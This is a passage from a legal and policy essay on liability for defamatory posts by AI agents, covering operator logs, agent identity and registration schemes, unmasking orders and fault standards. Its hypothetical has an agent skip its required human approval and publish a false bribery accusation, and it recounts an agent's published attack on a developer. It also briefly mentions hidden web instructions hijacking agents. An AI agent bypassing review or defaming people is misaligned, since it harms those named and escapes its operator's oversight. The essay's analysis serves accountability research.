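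The intent requirement protects careless operators, and probably some dishonest ones who can pass for careless. Deposited fingerprints would help, because they can prove that a log existed shortly before it disappeared. A court would still have to decide what to infer from the loss. In the missing messages, Nair might have told the agent to lie about Hale, or merely to be less polite. In MJ Rathbun's case, the reported deletion makes it somewhat more likely that the operator ordered the attack, but it is hardly enough on its own to prove it.

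A law could go further and shift the burden of proof, presuming that the operator directed the statement or failed to take reasonable care unless the operator proves otherwise. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, contains a related rule. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this. The directive does not cover harm to reputation alone, so it would not help Hale, but a similar presumption could apply to operators.

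The argument for shifting the burden is that Nair can easily keep a log and Hale cannot keep one at all. Shifting it would also cover operators who never logged anything, which a rule about destroyed evidence would not. But an honest hobbyist whose disk fails might have to pay for a statement they neither wanted nor could have prevented. Operators would also benefit from inventing records, unless courts gave more weight to logs that someone else had written or timestamped.

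A narrow version of the presumption seems defensible. An operator who lets an agent publish about named people without review, and keeps no record of the agent's instructions, could be required to prove what they were. The presumption would not apply if the operator proved that the log was lost through no fault of its own. Hale would still have to show that the post was false and had harmed him.

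*AI and Liability* argues more simply that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If Nair were liable for the post as she would be for an employee's, Hale would need Nair's messages much less, though they could still show whether Nair had acted carelessly or maliciously.

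## Linking an agent to an identifiable person or company

A court can presume the worst about a missing log only after someone has found the operator who lost it. Priya Nair is easy to find because her name is on her newsletter. Suppose the false headline about Tom Hale had appeared on an anonymous blog called Millbrook Watch, and Hale had obtained the agent's complete, unaltered log. He could read every draft and instruction, but the account listed would be "millbrookwatch", a login registered with a free email address, so he still would not know whom to sue.

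Better logging would not identify the person or company behind an agent, because software records the login, key or token it receives, and none of these has to correspond to a legal name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that some online services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous user. A digital signature also does not show who holds the key. Moltbook checks that a human is behind each new agent, but the check links the agent only to an X account, which can also be pseudonymous.

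### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) divides the problem of identifying AI systems in two. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Thick identity tells AI agents apart by sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units that each pursue coherent goals.

Thick identity is meant to let the law reward and punish AI agents themselves, for instance by seizing their funds. Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate why identity matters. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. The problem is much harder with AI systems. When an agent creates seventeen copies of itself for one short task, it is unclear whether penalizing any one copy would affect whatever made the decision.

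Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity the more urgent of the two, because operators cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. They may be right about deterrence across a whole economy, but someone in Hale's position needs thin identity first, because present law does not let him sue software. Proof that the agent behind Millbrook Watch had also written forty posts elsewhere, in pursuit of the same goals, would not identify its operator. He needs to tell agents apart only well enough to avoid blaming the wrong operator.

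### Identifiers for agent instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's continuing session with it. The company that runs the system for the user would issue the ID. Each ID would contain a unique string and could link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

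The agent sends its ID to each website it contacts. The website has to rule out three kinds of fraud: altering an ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods for binding an ID to a particular output can in principle deal with these.

This kind of ID works across services, whereas a website's own access token only identifies an account on that website. In one of the paper's scenarios, a person has an agent create several sub-agents, possibly run by different companies, to make scam calls. The telephone company gives the police the sub-agents' IDs, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

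The ID itself doesn't identify the user, though. It can be traced to a person or company only if the company that issued it knows who its customer is and is willing, or legally obliged, to disclose that. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think including a user's identity in the ID may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. They also leave open how the scheme would work for people who run agents themselves, as OpenClaw users do. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which switched between model providers, might get a different ID from each one, with nothing linking the IDs. Users can also lend their IDs, or break the link by copying the contents of one session into a new one.

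### Binding an agent to a legal person

Identity binding would show which person or company is behind an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe two steps, confirming who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The first step might use a passport or a company registration, and the second produces a record that the agent belongs to that person or company, much as a vehicle registry connects a number plate to a driver. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone has a good reason to need it, as internet providers do with subscribers' details in criminal investigations.

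The confirmation fails if the operator uses a stolen identity or hides behind a shell company. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states let people form limited liability companies without disclosing the owners, so Hale might still be unable to find anyone behind a correctly registered company. The link can also fail if the identity travels with the text, because anyone can strip it out of the file's metadata and may be able to remove a watermark.

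The intermediary might also be careless. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it advertised. One study found that websites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An intermediary that earned a fee for every agent it registered would have a similar incentive not to check carefully.

### One post with a delegation token

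South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, combine an agent identifier with a link to its user. Their design uses tokens, which are small pieces of signed data, and extends the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The company that vouches for the user, such as Google, is called the identity provider. Nair's false headline would travel like this:

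1. Nair signs in to her identity provider, which issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, permits the agent to publish on the Millbrook Letter's blog, and expires at the end of the year.
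4. On Monday at 06:06, the agent sends the blog's host the headline and the delegation token.
5. The host checks Nair's signature, the expiry date, whether she has revoked the token, whether the other two tokens are valid, and whether she has permitted publishing.
6. The host publishes the post and stores a record of the tokens.
7. When Hale complains, the host can see which user authorised the agent. If the record doesn't include her name, he can ask a court to order the identity provider to disclose it.

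Agents often act through the user's own login, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation because it hides the agent from the website. A token that names both the user and the agent would show the host that Nair's agent sent the post, rather than Nair herself.

The design depends on how well the user's identity is checked at sign-in. South and colleagues allow that identity to be just an email account. If the operator of Millbrook Watch opened one under a false name, every signature would be valid, but the tokens would identify an invented person. A valid token also shows only that Nair let the agent publish, not that she had seen this headline. The token would look the same if hidden instructions on a web page had hijacked the agent.

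Longer chains are harder to trace. If Nair's agent used another company's agent to place the post, the host might see only that company's credentials. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common sign-in protocol, would require services to check the entire chain and would prevent any agent from passing on more authority than it had received. But *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that no standard for verifying such chains was in use.

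### Registries and A-corps

A public registry would give hosts one place to check an agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An operator registers an agent with a third party, proves who is responsible for it, and receives a pseudonymous identifier. A host can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or request more information, such as what the agent is allowed to do and who approved it. If the agent causes harm, the responsible party's name is revealed only through due process of law.

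The identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing sign-in systems means that each website gets a different one. This prevents websites from tracking an agent by comparing records. It also means Hale would need the registry's help to learn that one agent had attacked him on three platforms. Checking is optional, so a host that never asks for an identifier will have none to give him.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. The owners would have to disclose who they are when they set it up. A national registry would store the A-corp's public key so that anyone could check its signatures. An AI manager would hold the private key and grant narrower permissions to other AIs. A host could check a post's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second. Hale could then identify the company to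 sue and trace its owner.

The law would treat anything signed with the company's key as the company's act, so nobody would need to work out which of its AIs wrote the headline. But an A-corp's owners would normally risk only what they had invested in it, so someone who sued an A-corp with £50 in the bank might recover little, although courts can sometimes make the owners of such companies pay. Operators could also pay somebody else to pose as the owner. *How to Count AIs* is unclear about who could look the owner up. It describes A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans, but also says that the owner's name need not reach the other party to a transaction unless legal process requires it.

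### What people have built so far

Most methods for linking an agent to an identifiable person or company are still proposals. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources in April 2026 and found no standard that covered an agent's identity from creation to accountability. Kurtz and Krawiecka report in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, opened a project on agent identity that year.

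| Scheme | State in 2026 | What it would tell a blog's host |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets users give an app access to an account | In wide use, but reliable for only one step of delegation | Which account authorised the agent |
| SPIFFE, which gives running programs short-lived credentials | Mature, mainly for companies' own systems | Which program is running, but not who told it what to write |
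| Draft agent standard at the IETF, an internet standards body | Security sections unfinished in April | Nothing yet |
| NIST project | Concept paper without instructions for building anything | Nothing yet |
| Registry of pseudonymous identifiers | Workshop design | That a responsible person is on file |
| A-corps | Bill before Argentina's Congress in August; similar proposal in Delaware in July | Which company acted |

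Companies often can't tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. Like a shared login, a shared key hides the person responsible.

OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can verify the signature. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent but not which customer sent the agent, so Hale would still need OpenAI's records. An OpenClaw agent that posts through an ordinary account needs no such signature. Neither Otsuka and colleagues nor Hadfield and colleagues mention a major publishing platform that requires an agent identifier for posts.

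### Court orders to unmask a speaker

For now, Hale would have to ask a court to order the host to disclose who is behind the account, as people already do with anonymous human writers.

US courts require claimants to justify this because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The tests vary by state. In *Dendrite v Doe* (2001), a software company wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had criticised it on a message board. A New Jersey appeals court held that a claimant must:

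1. try to notify the anonymous speaker, for instance on the same message board, and allow time to object
2. identify the exact statements
3. set out a legally valid claim
4. produce evidence for each element of the claim

The judge then weighs the strength of the plaintiff's case and the need for the speaker's name against the speaker's right to anonymity. Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

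In *Doe v Cahill* (2005), an anonymous blogger had accused a Delaware town councillor of "mental deterioration". The state's supreme court kept the notice requirement but replaced the separate weighing of interests with a requirement for enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, at which a judge decides whether a claim is strong enough for trial. The councillor did not have to show what the blogger knew or intended, since he could hardly do that without knowing who the blogger was. He still lost, because the court thought readers would take the posts as opinion.

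Hale would have a good chance under either test. The headline makes a factual claim, the council's register shows that the claim is false, and an accusation of taking money is plainly damaging to a councillor. Shambaugh might have found it harder to unmask MJ Rathbun's operator this way because much of the attack, apart from its invented details, was opinion about his motives.

The notice requirement works less well with agents. A notice in the comments may reach only the agent, especially if the agent has instructions to answer mentions itself, as MJ Rathbun did. If the operator does see the notice, they may have time to delete evidence, which is another reason to ask the host early to preserve its records.

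It is also unclear how much protection an operator deserves as an anonymous speaker if they say the text isn't theirs. An operator who never read the post has a weaker claim to be its speaker, and by asking for a speaker's protection they come close to adopting the post as their own.

In England, Hale would apply for a Norwich Pharmacal order. It is named after a 1974 case in which the House of Lords ordered customs officials to disclose the names of importers who were infringing a company's patent. An applicant has to show that there was arguably a wrong, that they need the information to seek redress, and that the party holding it was mixed up in the wrongdoing, even innocently. The court then considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

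An English court may refuse to order a website to help identify someone who has only posted insults. In *Sheffield Wednesday v Hargreaves* (2007), a judge ordered a football fans' website to help identify people who had made serious accusations against the club's management, but not people whose posts were merely abusive or jokes. The applicant usually has to pay the costs of the company that hands over the information. If that company is American, an English order may be hard to enforce, though a US federal court can order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case.

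### When the host's records lead nowhere

An order can only make a company disclose the records it has. In *Cahill*, the blog's owner supplied an internet address that belonged to the cable company Comcast, which knew who its customer was. An agent's address may instead belong to a rented server, and the server company may have a card payment on file, or only a cryptocurrency transfer and another throwaway email address. Each company in the chain may require a separate order, possibly in another country, and the login records may expire in the meantime.

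Many courts let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant, but the deadline for suing still matters. For defamation, it is normally one year in England and between one and three years in most US states. In many US courts, suing "John Doe" in time does not by itself let the claimant add the real name after the deadline. If Hale never finds the operator, he can only turn to others, such as the host, and their liability to him is a separate question.

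### Anonymity, surveillance and burdens on hobbyists

Making agents traceable would also endanger people with good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, an employee of the paving firm who knows about real bribes might use an agent to write about them so that her writing style doesn't identify her. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can put people at risk, discourage whistleblowing and suppress new ideas. The US Supreme Court has also protected anonymous political writing, striking down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

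The usual reply is that a registry can keep the name secret unless a court orders its release. If the court applied something like the *Dendrite* test, the employee would be about as safe from a weak lawsuit as an anonymous blogger is now. But a blogger can now choose to tell nobody who she is, while with a registry she would have to trust that nobody hacks it and that no government pressures its staff.

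South Korea's experience suggests that collecting names creates a serious risk of data theft. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding no clear reduction in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule applied to humans, and identification might do more good with agents because they can publish far more than a person can, but collecting the names would be just as dangerous.

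Identification can also expose law-abiding people's use of agents. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider could track an agent across services. Chan, Kolt and colleagues add that a long-lived ID could reveal its user's preferences to advertisers and political campaigns, which might then try to influence the agent. Websites learn less if an agent uses a different identifier on each one (pairwise identifiers) or presents credentials that prove a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible. Neither method stops the registry's operator from knowing who runs which agent.

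Requiring agents to be linked to an identifiable person or company would burden hobbyists most. Chan, Kolt and colleagues worry that websites might lock out people who run their own agents, or force them to use a commercial service. They suggest a free automated scheme modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do for almost nothing. Checking a passport costs more, and somebody has to store the result.

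Limiting the requirement to risky activities would spare many hobbyists. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents contact people or move large sums of money. Arbel and colleagues mention a lighter version of their scheme for areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, but it would probably not cover Millbrook Watch.

People who intend harm can choose not to register, and no model provider can make them if they run an open-weight model on their own computers. Arbel and colleagues don't expect market pressure to solve this. Hale never chose to deal with the agent, so he could not ask for its credentials, and some platforms would rather not ask. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses and platforms to check agents' credentials, and suggest making those that fail to check jointly liable. Chan, Kolt and colleagues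 prefer a milder approach, in which services could limit how much an unidentified agent does but should not shut it out.

Either approach requires the host to recognise agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from machines, as unreliable. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people would face extra friction in proving they are not agents. An operator can also let the agent use a human's login, paste in its text by hand, or publish from a rented server instead of a blogging platform.

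Registration would probably identify careless operators more often than malicious ones. That would still be useful, since Shambaugh thinks the attack on him more likely came from carelessness than from an operator's order. If GitHub had required registration, someone running a "social experiment" might well have registered or dropped the project. A determined harasser would be about as hard to find as an anonymous human is today.

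## Whether a person can be liable for a statement nobody read

Once Tom Hale knows that Priya Nair runs the agent behind the false headline, he can sue her for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. She will probably reply that she never read it. Her log supports this claim, because it shows that the software published the headline without requesting the approval her instructions required.

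In the United States, that reply is a strong defence when a public official sues but a weak one when a private person does. It offers almost no protection against a claim in Germany for an order to stop repeating a statement, and it probably fails in England too.

### Rulings on companies' own AI systems

The closest rulings concern systems that companies ran under their own names, not agents that an operator set up with somebody else's model. In 2026, Munich's regional court ruled against Google (LG München I, 2026), and a Delaware judge issued an opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Two older cases are *Walters v. OpenAI*, whose order Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Thompson (2024) summarises in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

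| Decision | Who answered for the statement | Part played by the lack of human review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, February 2024: a chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares | Air Canada | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Final, but a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts |
| Kiel Regional Court, February 2024: a business-data site wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for having no assets | The site's operator | No excuse, because the operator had chosen to publish automatically | First-instance judgment |
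| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025: ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement | Nobody | Not enough by itself to show carelessness | Trial-court judgment for OpenAI |
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2025: the chatbot Grok posted on X that a campaign group lived on taxpayers' money | xAI, Grok's developer | No excuse, because the post appeared on xAI's own account | Interim order |
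| Munich Regional Court, May 2026: a Google AI Overview linked two publishing companies to scams | Google | No excuse, because Google could have compared the summary with its sources | Interim order, and Google said it would appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, July 2026: Google's AI allegedly accused an activist of rape and other crimes | Undecided | Undecided | Going ahead to the gathering of evidence |

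The Kiel and Hamburg cases are most like Hale's because the software put the text where anyone could read it. In the *Walters*, *Moffatt* and Munich cases, the system was answering somebody's question.

### The elements of a defamation claim

Courts divide the claim up in different ways, but it usually has four parts:

1. a false and damaging statement of fact about an identifiable person
2. publication, meaning that somebody other than that person receives it
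3. fault on the defendant's part, where the law requires it
4. harm

**A false statement of fact.** LG München I notes that a statement's meaning depends only on how a reasonable and unbiased public would understand the words, not on what the speaker intended or how the person described reads them. Hale's headline therefore means the same thing whether or not Nair read it.

Nair might argue that nobody takes AI text as fact, an argument that succeeded in *Walters*, but on unusual facts. The only reader there was a journalist who knew that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the output also contained contradictions and other red flags. Nair's readers saw an ordinary headline in a local newsletter. HIIG argues that producing a text automatically does not make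 it less credible and may even make it seem more objective, since it has no human author with an obvious interest.

Nobody read the headline before it appeared, but people in the town read it afterwards, and one reader besides Hale is enough for publication. It is less certain that Nair published it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines publication as communicating a statement, intentionally or by a negligent act, to someone other than the person it defames. If a burglar steals a diary and reads it aloud, the diarist normally hasn't communicated its contents intentionally or negligently, and so hasn't published them.

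Nair intended her agent to publish posts, but not this one, and she had told it to ask before naming anyone. She can therefore deny publishing the headline intentionally. She still published it negligently if she should have foreseen that the agent might skip the approval step. MJ Rathbun's operator has a weaker defense, having told the agent to blog frequently and to respond to people without asking.

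It is usually easier to show that people read a web page than a chatbot's answers, which can differ for every user. Robby Starbuck, the activist in the Delaware case, relied partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not reasonably claim the AI was habitually wrong and also rely on its figure. Judge Adams let him use the figure for now because a Delaware claim survives at this stage if success is merely possible. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss these unusually permissive rules.

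Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. In England and Wales, a claimant must show that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks this would be difficult if the statement's only reader did not believe it. Hale would find serious harm easier to show, because his voters read the newsletter.

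Two other claims, both against Google, involve clearer losses than Walters's. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025, saying customers had cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert booking after a Google AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. His Ontario lawsuit was still pending in June 2026, according to Schneier on Security.

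### Fact and opinion in the MJ Rathbun post

Shambaugh would have more trouble than Hale with the first element. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper column implied that a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The US Supreme Court held that a writer cannot escape liability by calling a claim an opinion if it implies a fact that somebody could prove false.

Most of the attack on Shambaugh is hard to prove false:

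- "Little fiefdom" is an insult.
- The claims that he acted from prejudice and feared for his work are guesses about his motives. American courts often treat such guesses as opinion when the writer sets out the facts behind them.
- The charge of hypocrisy rests on two speed-up figures. Anyone can check them, but if they are right, only the agent's conclusion is left to dispute.
- The invented details are the best basis for a claim, but each would have to damage his reputation as well as being untrue.

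An American defamation claim would therefore be doubtful even if the operator had read and approved every word.

German law gives less protection to opinions that rest on false facts. LG München I treated the statement that one publisher was "known for" dubious business practices as an opinion. The court still banned it because it depended largely on an invented connection with other companies. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's conviction.

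Under English law, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. An operator who never read a post can lose this defence, because they can hardly claim to have agreed with it. There is an exception for people who publish another person's opinion, but it does not cover an agent's opinion because an agent is not a person.

### The defence "I did not know what it said"

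Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists one version of this defence among the arguments open to AI companies. A model's invented statements do not result from human choice, the argument goes, so they cannot meet a legal test of intent or recklessness. An operator could put it like this:

1. I did not read the statement before the agent published it.
2. So I did not know what it said.
3. If I did not know what it said, I could not have known or suspected that it was false.
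4. A person is liable for a false statement only if they knew or suspected that it was false.
5. So I am not liable.

Whether an operator read a post is a question of evidence, and nobody can check it for MJ Rathbun's operator. Even if an operator didn't read a post, it does not follow that they didn't know what it said. An operator who tells an agent to accuse Hale of corruption knows roughly what the post will say, and so does one who has read the agent's summary.

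The third premise is mostly right about a particular sentence, and an American precedent supports it. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement without checking it against its own news files, which would have revealed the errors in it. The Supreme Court held that having those files did not show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew it was false. Nair is in a similar position, because her agent had saved a copy of the correct register entry but she had not seen it.

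The defence usually fails at its fourth premise, which describes only part of American law. *Sullivan* established that public officials must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later cases extended the rule to public figures. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that the evidence must also be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than in most civil cases. For private people, *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) lets each state choose its own standard, provided it requires some fault. Most states have chosen negligence, so a careless defendant can be liable without having suspected that the statement was false.

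Under US law, Hale, an elected councillor, would have to prove actual malice. Shambaugh is probably a private person. MJ Rathbun's operator might call him a public figure in the debate over AI-written code, but could not rely on the fame Shambaugh gained from the attack. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure.

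### Carelessness in setting up and supervising an agent

A private claimant can accept that the operator never read the post and argue that failing to read it was negligent. *Walters* shows that the claimant will need evidence of what a careful person would have done.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes invent facts. The court rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every error, however much care they took. Walters had offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and he did not answer an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading".

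Someone suing an operator could fill that gap more easily. Nobody can read every answer ChatGPT gives, but newsletter editors normally read their headlines, and IMDA's guidance already advises organisations to require approval for an agent's external communications. Goldman observes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets its own industry standard, while smaller companies may be at a disadvantage. A hobbyist with no procedures would be at a greater disadvantage.

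A rough test of negligence comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge. It treats a person as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that one in 200 of Nair's weekly posts makes a false accusation that does £10,000 of damage. The expected loss is £50 per post. If she would catch half of those accusations by checking each post for ten minutes, her ten minutes prevent £25 of expected harm. These figures are invented, and courts rarely do the sum, but it shows why skipping review is harder to excuse for one post a week than for a chatbot with millions of users.

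Nair required approval, so she has a better defense than MJ Rathbun's operator. A court would ask whether she reasonably relied on that rule. If it was only a written instruction to the model, she could have learned that models sometimes ignore such instructions. Her reliance would be easier to defend if the software's maker had promised to hold every draft. Her supervision also matters, because if the agent had skipped the approval step every Monday for two months, she would have to explain why she had not noticed.

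### Not looking and avoiding the truth

Failing to check a statement before publishing it does not by itself amount to actual malice. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a political candidate went on television and read out a union member's false accusations against a deputy sheriff without checking them. The US Supreme Court ruled for the candidate, holding that recklessness requires the defendant to have actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, whether or not a reasonable person would have investigated first.

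The court added that defendants cannot win just by swearing that they believed a story. A jury may infer that the defendant doubted the story if the defendant made it up, if it came only from an unverified anonymous phone call, or if it was so improbable that only a reckless person would have repeated it. These examples assume that the defendant knew what the story said, so they don't fit an unread post well.

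*Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) can help a claimant. An Ohio newspaper reported that a candidate for judge had used improper promises to get a witness's help. Its staff did not interview the person who could most easily have confirmed or denied the story, and did not listen to a recording the candidate had given them. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper, holding that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, although failing to investigate is not enough by itself.

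MJ Rathbun's operator often told the agent "you respond, dont ask me". This looks more like indifference than deliberate avoidance, and under *St. Amant* indifference is probably not enough. The newspaper's staff avoided evidence about a particular accusation that they had reason to doubt, whereas the operator's instruction applied to everything and, as far as anyone knows, the operator had no specific accusation in mind. The case would be different if an earlier post had made a similar false accusation, if the software had flagged the draft as possibly defamatory, or if the operator had told the agent to stop sending its drafts about Shambaugh.

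A complaint can affect whether the operator is liable. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Judge Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the staff responsible, who then did nothing. If Starbuck can prove that, it would be evidence of actual malice. The letters were not before the court, so nobody outside the dispute knows what they contain.

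When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove the state of mind of the individuals responsible for the publication. Adams noted that there is little case law on how to do this when the words came from an AI system that many people manage. State of mind is easier to prove when an agent has a single operator. After Hale complains, Nair cannot plausibly say she did not know about the accusation, and if her agent repeats it the following Monday, she will have trouble denying recklessness.

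Her liability is less clear if she merely leaves the first post up. Under the *Restatement*, people would be liable for statements that they know are displayed on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court let a jury decide whether a tavern had published a message on its toilet wall by not removing it after a complaint. But actual malice normally depends on what the defendant knew at publication. In *Sullivan*, the newspaper's failure to retract was not enough to prove it, although Adams cites later authority that a refusal to retract can support an inference of malice. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the negative reaction while the attack was still online, so this uncertainty would matter a good deal in a claim by Shambaugh.

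### What a log showing that nobody looked would prove

The entry "Approver: none" in Nair's log can help either side, because it supports her claim of ignorance and also proves that nobody reviewed the post.

| Claim | What the claimant must show about the operator | Likely effect of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, United States | Knowledge that the statement was false, or serious doubts | Helps the operator, unless other entries show that she had a warning |
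| Private person, most US states | Carelessness | Helps the claimant |
| Anyone, England | No fault for the basic claim | Little effect on the claim, but weakens some defences |
| Order to stop, Germany | No fault | Little effect |
| Damages, Germany | Intent or carelessness | Helps the claimant |

The rule in the first row seems to give American operators an incentive not to read what their agents write about politicians. Not reading protects only operators who would have doubted the draft, because an operator who reads it and honestly believes it is equally safe from a finding of actual malice. The incentive is still a bad one, since operators with doubts are the people a review step is supposed to stop.

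Other entries may matter more than the missing approval. A message from Nair asking whether the £4,000 story is true would show that she had doubts. A line in the model's reasoning such as "this may be defamatory" would not by itself show doubt on her part if she never saw it, because it resembles the unread files in *Sullivan*. A notification that she opened and dismissed would be much stronger evidence against her. Whether agency law could treat the software's information as hers is a separate question.

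### Countries that need less proof of fault

English defamation law does not generally require the claimant to prove fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had published a comic sketch about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. Since a writer can be liable for defaming a man he thinks he has made up, Nair would gain little by saying that she did not know what her newsletter said about Hale. She would also bear the burden of proving that the headline was true.

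Nair's best argument in England is that she did not publish the statement. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), a judge held that Google did not publish the extracts its search engine displayed, largely because the process was automatic and nobody at Google chose the words. But those words came from other people's websites, whereas Nair's agent wrote a new sentence for her newsletter on a subject she had assigned. Tedone considers who publishes an AI-generated statement to be one of the hardest open questions in English law.

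English law has a defence for people who innocently help to distribute a statement and take reasonable care in doing so. It is not available to anyone with editorial responsibility for the content or the decision to publish it. That almost certainly excludes the editor of a newsletter, and probably excludes anyone who gives an agent a blog and can switch it off.

In Germany, someone whose rights are violated by a statement can ask a court to stop it without proving fault, but damages normally require intent or negligence. The data site in the Kiel case argued that its software had processed the register notices automatically, with no human involved in the error. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had deliberately used software to publish on its site. An operator who never reads an agent's posts has made a similar choice to publish through software.

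In the Munich case, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. The AI Overview then began with "Yes" and described a company known for dubious practices. One of its sources was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced similar text.

LG München I rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information. The overview made claims that none of the linked pages contained, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. It also rejected the argument that users could check the links, because the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. The court compared users of AI Overviews to people who read only a newspaper's front page.

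The court also reasoned that if Google were not directly liable, the publishers might have had nobody to sue over some of the false claims. The linked websites had not made those claims, and a search engine ordinarily has to act only on obvious violations. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but the court treated the gap as a reason to hold Google responsible. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was "ordinary enough".

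The ruling is limited to an interim order to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach and no damages. The court left open whether the duty to check a statement begins only once somebody complains, because the publishers had complained. It also refused to ban a claim that one publisher worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google and the publishers had not shown that it was false. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

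The court attributed the overview to Google because Google offered the AI and was the only party able to influence it. That reasoning is harder to apply to an OpenClaw agent because the operator controls the instructions and the blog, while another company controls the model.

### Responsibility for the content and for the system

HIIG distinguishes legal responsibility for a particular harmful statement (content responsibility) from legal responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce such statements (system responsibility). It suggests that system responsibility may suit cases like MJ Rathbun's better, because no human decided what the agent would say.

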